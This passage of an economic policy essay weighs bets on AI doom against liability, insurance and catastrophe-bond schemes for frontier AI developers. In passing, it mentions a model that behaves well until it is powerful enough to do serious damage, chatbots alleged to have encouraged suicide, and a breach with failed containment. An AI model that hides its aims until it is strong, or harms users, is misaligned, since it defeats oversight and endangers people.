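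The forecasters also challenged Taleb to be as open about results as they were. They wanted to see the performance of Universa Investments, a fund he works with that sells protection against market crashes. Taleb and his co-authors answered that a single track record can't settle a mathematical question, that trading records can hide tail risk, and that qualified investors could see the audited returns anyway. They then asked why the forecasters, if they were so good, weren't rich.

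That question undercuts their own answer, because if a fund's profits can't show that Taleb is right, the forecasters' lack of profits doesn't prove them wrong either. Caplan had answered a similar taunt from Cowen in *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option* by pointing out that a correct forecast earns nothing in the stock market if share prices already reflect it.

Taleb's objection that yes/no questions ignore the size of an event has much less force for human extinction. A war can kill two hundred people or a million, but extinction kills everyone. The problem with betting on extinction is that a winner could not collect, because no one would be alive.

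### Paying the pessimist first

If someone bets that AI will kill everyone and it does, he can't collect his winnings, just as the victims can't collect damages. So he can lose money on an ordinary bet but can't profit from it.

A bet on doom can work if the optimist pays first. The pessimist can spend the money right away, and he repays it with a premium if the world survives. Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for many years that AI could end humanity. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

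The largest prepaid doom bet is between Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities, and Greg Colbourn, who supports PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt the development of advanced AI. Colbourn expected artificial general intelligence within five years and thought it had about a 90 percent chance of bringing doom. Under the terms described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a small bet that Colbourn also took, on Caplan's terms, in April 2026.

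To see what these bets reveal, let D be the pessimist's estimate of the chance of doom before repayment, T the number of years, and *r* the yearly rate at which he discounts later money. For each euro he receives, he repays two if the world survives. He breaks even when 1 = 2(1 − D)/(1 + r)ᵀ, which gives

D = 1 − (1 + r)ᵀ/2.

| | Caplan–Yudkowsky | Grilo–Colbourn | Caplan–Colbourn |
|---|---|---|---|
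| Agreed | 2017 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Paid at the start | $100 | €10,000 | $250 |
| Owed if the world survives, plus inflation | $200 | €20,000 | $500 |
| Years to run | 13 | 3.67 | 3.7 |
| Yearly interest above inflation | 5.5% | 21% | 21% |
| Break-even chance of doom, no discounting | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Break-even chance of doom, 5% discount rate | 6% | 40% | 40% |

The last two rows show how much depends on the discount rate. At a 5 percent discount rate, the 2017 bet was fair for anyone who thought doom before 2030 had a 6 percent chance. Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent after inflation. He likes the 2026 bet better because he doubles his money in under four years. He also thinks pessimists should find it more attractive, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected. But at these prices, they need to be far more pessimistic than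 in 2017 for the bet to be fair.

The optimist's side is no easier to interpret. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, so it hardly affected his decision, and he mainly had to judge whether Colbourn would pay. He reckoned that shares would earn him 5 percent, so the bet was worthwhile if he could expect at least 60 percent of the repayment, and he expected 90 percent.

### Is it just a loan?

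The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's 2017 announcement how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Readers of Grilo's post made the same objection with numbers. Someone who borrows €10,000 owes about €14,200 after 3.67 years at 10 percent interest, and about €16,700 at 15 percent. Colbourn promised €20,000 plus inflation, so a loan at either rate would be cheaper than the bet, whatever the chance of doom.

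Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no steady income, despite his assets. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent, but the rate might rise, and he could lose his collateral if prices fell. These limits explain why he in particular might accept poor terms, so his acceptance reflects his access to credit as well as his fear of AI.

A second objection, which readers attributed to Yudkowsky, is that Colbourn can't both guarantee repayment and benefit from the bet. If he locks €20,000 away so that Grilo can be sure of the money, he gives up the use of €20,000 to get €10,000, and would do better to donate his own money straight away. If he doesn't lock it away, Grilo has to trust him to repay.

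Colbourn answered by offering his reputation as the guarantee, which he said was worth more to him than the sum at stake. He thought a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't have been enforceable. He also didn't regard the repayment money as wasted, because he put his chance of surviving the next five years at about even and expected his investments to more than double if he did. Above all, he thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 could do far more good than twice as much in 2028. These replies make the bet reasonable for someone who wants to prevent doom, but they do little to justify it for someone who merely expects doom, since he would need to spend the money on himself and have some way of repaying it later.

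Colbourn bet largely for publicity. He called signalling his "major motivation" and would have preferred an opponent who was hostile to his cause. One reader disliked public bets that lose money on paper but make up for it in attention, because they make it harder to tell what the bettor believes. Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, on a Go match and on Donald Trump's election, and joked that he was betting to harness Caplan's habit of winning to save the world. He warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

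Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 50 percent and borrows all he can also faces a 50 percent chance of surviving and going bankrupt. Such a person may also care more about improving the odds than about enjoying the money.

### What bond prices can tell

If few individuals will bet on doom, perhaps the bond market does it for them. In the standard economic model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

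impatience + yearly chance of extinction + θ × expected growth,

where θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. People who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, pointed out that both hopes and fears of advanced AI should therefore push rates up. Yet rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either such AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

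Later evidence has made this argument harder to use. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) examines US government bond yields around the time of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

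Good news about AI thus coincided with lower rates, the opposite of what the simple argument predicts. To explain this with θ at 2, a typical release would have had to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors expect more growth. For instance, the gains may go to wealthy people who save most of them, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Bond investors do seem to react to AI, but nobody can infer a probability of doom from the yields.

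### Bets on something short of doom

A proxy bet replaces extinction with something both sides will be alive to see. Several such bets are about economic growth. In 2023 Caplan bet Barnett that world output would not rise more than 30 percent above its previous peak in any single year before 2043. Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, also covers disaster. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044. Otherwise he pays $1,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six.

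The largest of these bets dates from August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, with Ho putting up $200,000. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Measuring from the peak excludes a rebound from recession, and only humans count toward the population. The stakes are not held in escrow, and MacAskill's share of any winnings goes to charity. Tabarrok, who would side with Moll, wrote on Marginal Revolution that he didn't think either side was bullshitting.

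The stakes imply a 20 percent chance of explosive growth, because 0.2 × $240,000 equals 0.8 × $60,000. But a dollar may be worth less to people in a suddenly much richer world. If it is worth half as much, the winnings count as $120,000, and the break-even chance rises to 33 percent. Moll and Ho's loss would also hurt them less in that world, so they could accept these odds even if they put the chance at 30 percent. Caplan and Barnett avoided part of the problem by setting their stakes in shares. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* explains that a fixed $2,000 would be trivial if Barnett turned out to be right.

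Smith's point about hedging also applies to a 2025 bet on the AI market. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, staked $5,000 against $25,000 from the trader Marcus Abramovitch that the market would crash by the end of 2026. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Ellen called his side a hedge, because a crash was when he would most want money to organise against the weakened companies. He put his chance of winning at about a quarter and later lowered his estimate to an eighth. By early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had earned too much for the crash criteria to be met, and Abramovitch asked for payment.

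Growth is a poor stand-in for doom. MacAskill could win his bet in a world that turns out wonderfully. Yudkowsky has said that a doubling of the world economy within four years, before the end, fits the views of his fellow researcher Paul Christiano better than his own. If AI kills everyone without a boom first, the result of a growth bet would be misleading.

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, suggested betting on protective policies instead, such as a moratorium on new data centres or an agreement between the United States and China. A pessimist who bets that a moratorium will pass wins money if he gets the policy he expects to prolong his life, and loses money only if he expects to die soon anyway. Suppose he gives the moratorium a 10 percent chance of passing, and expects to survive with 90 percent probability if it passes and 50 percent if it doesn't. If money matters to him only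 when he survives, he should pay up to about 17 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the moratorium passes.

This gives the pessimist a reason to bet, but an onlooker who sees him pay 17 cents would conclude that he thinks the moratorium more likely than he does. Respondents to Lermen raised other difficulties. Someone who wants money to reduce the risk may find it most useful when a policy narrowly fails, so it isn't obvious which side to take. A bet on the moratorium also rewards anybody who can block it, and ties up money that could have gone towards passing it. One respondent rejected the whole demand, asking whether people who feared nuclear war were hypocrites for not rearranging their finances.

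### Refusing the bet

Someone who puts the chance of AI doom before 2030 at 20 percent is extremely worried by any ordinary standard. He should still refuse Caplan's 2026 terms, which at a 5 percent discount rate make sense only for someone who puts the chance above 40 percent. Even someone at 60 percent should refuse them if a bank will lend to him at 10 percent interest. Refusing therefore isn't good evidence of insincerity, and it isn't evidence of whether AI is dangerous. At most it suggests that the person either isn't very confident of early doom or has a better way to borrow.

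Caplan has a stronger case against people who refuse every bet. If somebody predicts mass unemployment within three years but won't bet on it at odds he considers generous, listeners have some reason to doubt him, although he may simply dislike gambling or distrust the other party. In 2025, the superforecaster David Manheim accepted a bet of this kind with Grilo, for $2,000, over whether American unemployment would stay below 8 percent in 2027. A pessimist who expects no visible warning before the end has no such bet to offer. His prediction is therefore very hard to check in time, which is a reasonable complaint about the prediction, but he may still believe it.

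## Would liability and insurance give AI developers skin in the game?

The companies that build advanced AI keep the revenue, but much of the harm from an accident would fall on people who never bought or used the product. If a model hacks into a business, the victim may have had no dealings with the developer. Bets don't change this, because they impose losses on forecasters rather than on the people who decide what to build. Some lawyers and campaigners therefore want the law to hold developers liable for the harm and to ensure that somebody can pay the damages.

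Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes this case in Taleb's vocabulary in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He objects that a system of paid AI auditors has "no party with that kind of skin in the game". Companies that sell AI insurance make similar arguments, and they would profit if the law forced developers to buy it. The reasoning comes from the economics of accident law, not from Taleb.

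### Strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and the company holds most of the evidence. A developer that has taken the precautions a court would expect owes nothing, so it has no financial reason to do more. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs saves the developer money, including one that no court would have thought of. Like Hammurabi's builder, the developer has a reason to use what it knows about hidden flaws.

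*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill along these lines from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. It covers general-purpose AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Strict liability applies if such a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, does $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim can collect the full sum from any of them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, is liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years afterwards.

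The bill also voids contracts that make customers reimburse the developer. Without that clause, a large AI company could use its bargaining power to shift its liability to smaller firms that can't inspect or fix the model.

If an accident killed 99 people and stayed below the other thresholds, the victims would have to rely on existing law. If the harm crossed a threshold, victims would still have to show that the model caused it, which could be hard if a terrorist had used both an AI and several textbooks. Strict liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay.

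### Insurers and auditors

Weil's remedy is to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer loses money on claims if it sets the premium too low and loses the client if it sets it too high, so it has reason to judge the risk accurately. It can make coverage conditional on safety measures and review the premium when a developer starts a large training run or releases a model's weights. It charges more if a system is hard to evaluate, which gives the developer a reason to be transparent.

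The rival plan relies on private auditors called independent verification organisations. The government licenses them, and the developer usually picks and pays them. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) supports the plan because specialists know more than legislators and compete with one another. Weil expects that competition to make the auditors lenient. Before 2008, issuers of mortgage securities could shop around for a credit-rating agency that would approve their securities, and he thinks AI developers would do the same with auditors.

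Defenders of auditors often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to certify the safety of electrical goods. Weil points out that fire insurers backed it in 1894, when they stood to lose their own money if buildings burned. He thinks manufacturers' payments do little harm today because the people who buy a toaster are also the people it might hurt, so they demand a safe one. An AI developer's customers have less reason to demand safety when the people at risk are strangers.

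Auditors could lose their licences under the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill published by the office of Representative Lori Trahan, if they approve models that turn out to be inadequately protected. But the same text would make licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries due to wilful misconduct. They would be in much the same position as the fund manager who loses his job at the first loss but pays none of it. Weil instead wants insurers to be liable for false risk assessments as well as for claims.

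Insurers also cover losses only up to a limit. Suppose a development practice carries a 1 percent chance each year of a $1 billion accident and a 0.01 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the insurer covers losses up to $5 billion.

| | Accident | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 1% | 0.01% | |
| Loss if it happens | $1 billion | $1 trillion | |
| Average yearly harm | $10 million | $100 million | $110 million |
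| Average yearly cost to the insurer | $10 million | $0.5 million | $10.5 million |

A premium based on the insurer's own losses would reflect less than a tenth of the harm. If the chance of catastrophe doubled, average harm would rise by $100 million a year and the premium by about $500,000. Weil concedes that extreme risks would hardly affect premiums, but argues that better containment and monitoring prevent small accidents as well as large ones. His example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The breach exposed weakened safeguards and failed containment. His argument seems right for security failures, but it is much less reassuring about a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious damage, because insurers would have no earlier, smaller claims to learn from.

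### Larger pools of money

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when an AI company causes more damage than it can pay for, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. Suppose five developers could each pay $50 billion and one of them causes $125 billion of damage, about as much as Hurricane Katrina did. Today the victims would receive no compensation for $75 billion of that damage. Under Friedman's plan, the other four developers would cover it, paying $18.75 billion each if they split it equally. Since each developer could have to pay for damage its rivals cause, it would have a reason to monitor them and share safety tools with them.

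Friedman would divide the bill according to risk, so that safer companies owe less. But the measures he suggests (computing power, model size and AI revenue) mostly reflect a company's size. Developers would get no discount for being careful unless the formula also included safety practices.

A company may also take more risk if its competitors will cover the excess. Friedman's cleanest answer is that competitors pay only after the responsible company has used up its own resources. But he doubts that such a company should always be left to fail, since it might be close to an important safety breakthrough. Rescuing it would also remove the filter effect, because the people who took the bad risk would stay in business.

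Nuclear power already has a scheme of this kind. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, American reactor owners buy private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident is costly enough. Cristian Trout, who works at the AI Underwriting Company, drew on this precedent in a 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, which recommends that frontier developers bear strict and exclusive liability for catastrophes, up to a limit, with compulsory insurance. Under exclusive liability, victims know whom to sue and one company knows that it will have to pay. The limit is harder to reconcile with skin in the game, since any loss above it falls on the victims or the taxpayer. In the nuclear scheme, the private insurance and the owners' shared contributions come to roughly $16 billion. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United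 States $16 trillion, a thousand times as much.

Investors could supply more money to cover damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors put money into a fund, and the developer pays them yearly interest. If a defined disaster occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. The trigger for payment could be a court award, which is accurate but slow, or a measurable event, which is fast but hard to define properly in advance.

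The proposal assumes an average yearly loss of 2 percent of the fund. Investors would want to recover that and earn another 8 to 12 percent for taking an unfamiliar risk, so developers would pay 10 to 14 percent of the fund each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. That is at most half of the $1 billion in damage at which the Future of Life Institute's bill takes effect, though the proposal envisages the fund growing to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

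A safety index would raise or lower each developer's payment, which is supposed to make developers more careful. The effect would probably be small at first. The FRONTIER Act's top tier consists of developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, and $10 million a year is about 0.3 percent of that rate. Whoever compiles the index would also face the same pressure to be lenient that the credit-rating agencies did.

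### Damages for near misses

Weil also proposes punitive damages to address losses that nobody could pay. When an accident could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would charge the developer a sum on top of compensation for the larger risk it took.

In the invented example, the catastrophe accounts for an average of $100 million of harm a year, but the court gets to charge for it only when the smaller accident happens, which is once in a hundred years on average. Each award must therefore carry a hundred times that amount:

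0.01% × $1 trillion ÷ 1% = $10 billion.

With $1 billion in compensation, the developer owes $11 billion. Its expected cost is 1 percent of that, or $110 million a year, which equals the average harm.

This works only if the developer has $11 billion in assets or insurance. With $5 billion, its expected cost drops to $50 million a year. Insurance may not cover the difference, because California and New York, among other states, generally don't let insurers pay punitive damages. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which is the ratio here. A legislature would probably have to write special rules.

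The court must also estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it thinks the catastrophe is ten times more likely, the extra award rises to $100 billion, and past data won't show which figure is right.

A fixed award would also give the developer a strong incentive to prevent, or hide, the small accidents that bring it to court, even if the catastrophe stayed just as likely. Suppose the developer halves the chance of the small accident and leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Average harm falls by $5 million a year, but if the award stays at $11 billion, the developer saves an average of $55 million a year in damages. To avoid this, the court would have to notice that small accidents had become less likely while the catastrophe had not, and raise the extra award to $20 billion. If a catastrophe would come without any smaller accident first, the court would have no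 earlier case in which to award the extra damages.

### Who bears the loss?

Insurance can weaken the incentive that liability creates. For example, a precaution might cost $3 million a year and halve a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 billion accident, saving $5 million a year on average. A developer that had to pay for its own accidents would take the precaution. A fully insured developer with a fixed premium would skip it because it would save nothing. A developer that bore 20 percent of each loss would also skip it, since it would save only $1 million a year. For the precaution to be worthwhile to the developer, it would have to bear more than 60 percent of each loss, or the insurer would have to observe the precaution and lower the premium. Weil calls for cost-sharing and continued monitoring, but much depends on how well the insurer can observe what happens inside the laboratory.

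Car insurance, which Weil offers as a model, has a mixed record. In a 2004 study, the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states between 1970 and 1998 and found that wider insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths. They also found about 6 percent more deaths where no-fault laws had reduced drivers' liability, a result that other economists dispute. If both findings are right, liability makes drivers more careful and insurance undoes some of that effect. Insurers can't monitor every driver, but they did build the inspection systems for steam boilers, which are a closer parallel to overseeing a handful of AI laboratories. Weil himself says that bearing risk is necessary for good verification but "not sufficient".

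Insurers may not want to cover AI developers. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Some insurers do cover limited risks. According to Weil, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and some Lloyd's underwriters cover losses from chatbot errors. He adds that insurers covered satellites and reactors before they had loss records for them. Still, a law requiring cover that nobody sold would in effect ban frontier development, and anyone who wants a ban should argue for it openly.

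Even a well-designed policy exposes the company, not the people who run it. Shareholders bear the cost of a judgment, while an executive who has already sold his shares keeps the money, as Lehman's executives did. Under the July FRONTIER Act, individuals could face up to ten years in prison for wilfully defying an emergency order, but not for causing harm. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*), but a company convicted as a developer could only be fined, since it can't be imprisoned.

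### Sharing the risk of extinction

An AI that killed everyone would kill its developers too, so they already have skin in the game for that risk. Many of them take the danger seriously but go on building. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts it at 10 to 25 percent. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said he had dragged his feet until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not".

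Suppose the head of a laboratory thinks the chance of extinction is 20 percent if he stays out of the race and 21 percent if he joins. Joining lowers his own chance of survival by one percentage point, and he may accept that in return for wealth and influence in the other 79 percent of cases. For the rest of humanity, the same increase in risk means 80 million more expected deaths. If he believes he is more careful than his rivals, he may even think joining makes everyone safer. Hammurabi's builder was in a different position, because his own work largely determined whether the house fell.

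The risk of a shared disaster therefore restrains people only to the extent that their own choices change the odds, and competition makes each developer's effect look small. A court judgment avoids this weakness because it depends on what one company did, but no court could issue one after an extinction. For lesser catastrophes, Friedman's plan would give developers a financial reason to restrain one another, although they might lack the power to do it.

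### Innovation and safe harbours

Opponents fear that liability would stop useful work, and economics partly supports them because a developer doesn't earn the full value of the benefits it creates. If a medical model brings the public $500 million in benefits, earns its developer $100 million and causes $150 million in expected harm, full liability makes it unprofitable even though society would be better off with it. A subsidy for the benefits would solve this without leaving victims uncompensated, but governments may not provide one. The objection is strongest against the open-weight rule, since a developer can't monitor or recall a model that strangers have copied and altered.

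Weil replies that an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford premiums, and that if a premium makes a practice unaffordable, the system is working. His reply is convincing when the premium reflects the actual risk, but less so when the insurer has charged extra because it knows little about the risk.

California's SB 813 would have created a safe harbour for AI developers. As Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explains, companies could have volunteered for certification to a higher standard of care in exchange for some protection from lawsuits. They would have known in advance what the law required instead of depending on a jury's hindsight. But a certified developer would have had little reason to fix a danger that the certifier had overlooked. The bill failed. Connecticut has since enacted what seems a better compromise, a pilot under which certification helps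 a company in court without giving it full immunity.

### The law in December 2026

People can already sue AI developers under ordinary state law. In November 2025, seven families did so, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Newer state laws do little to extend this liability, since those in California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

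Several federal proposals address AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over defective design or a failure to warn, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate draft, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that the draft CLAIM Act, which Trahan released in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

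The FRONTIER Act has gone to committee in the House. Its July text would have overridden state rules on AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but not generally applicable law, so victims could still have sued developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists audits and penalties, including up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order, but no duty to carry insurance or compensate anyone.

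Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) grouped it with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so the arrangement Weil warned about may be in place well before any duty to insure.
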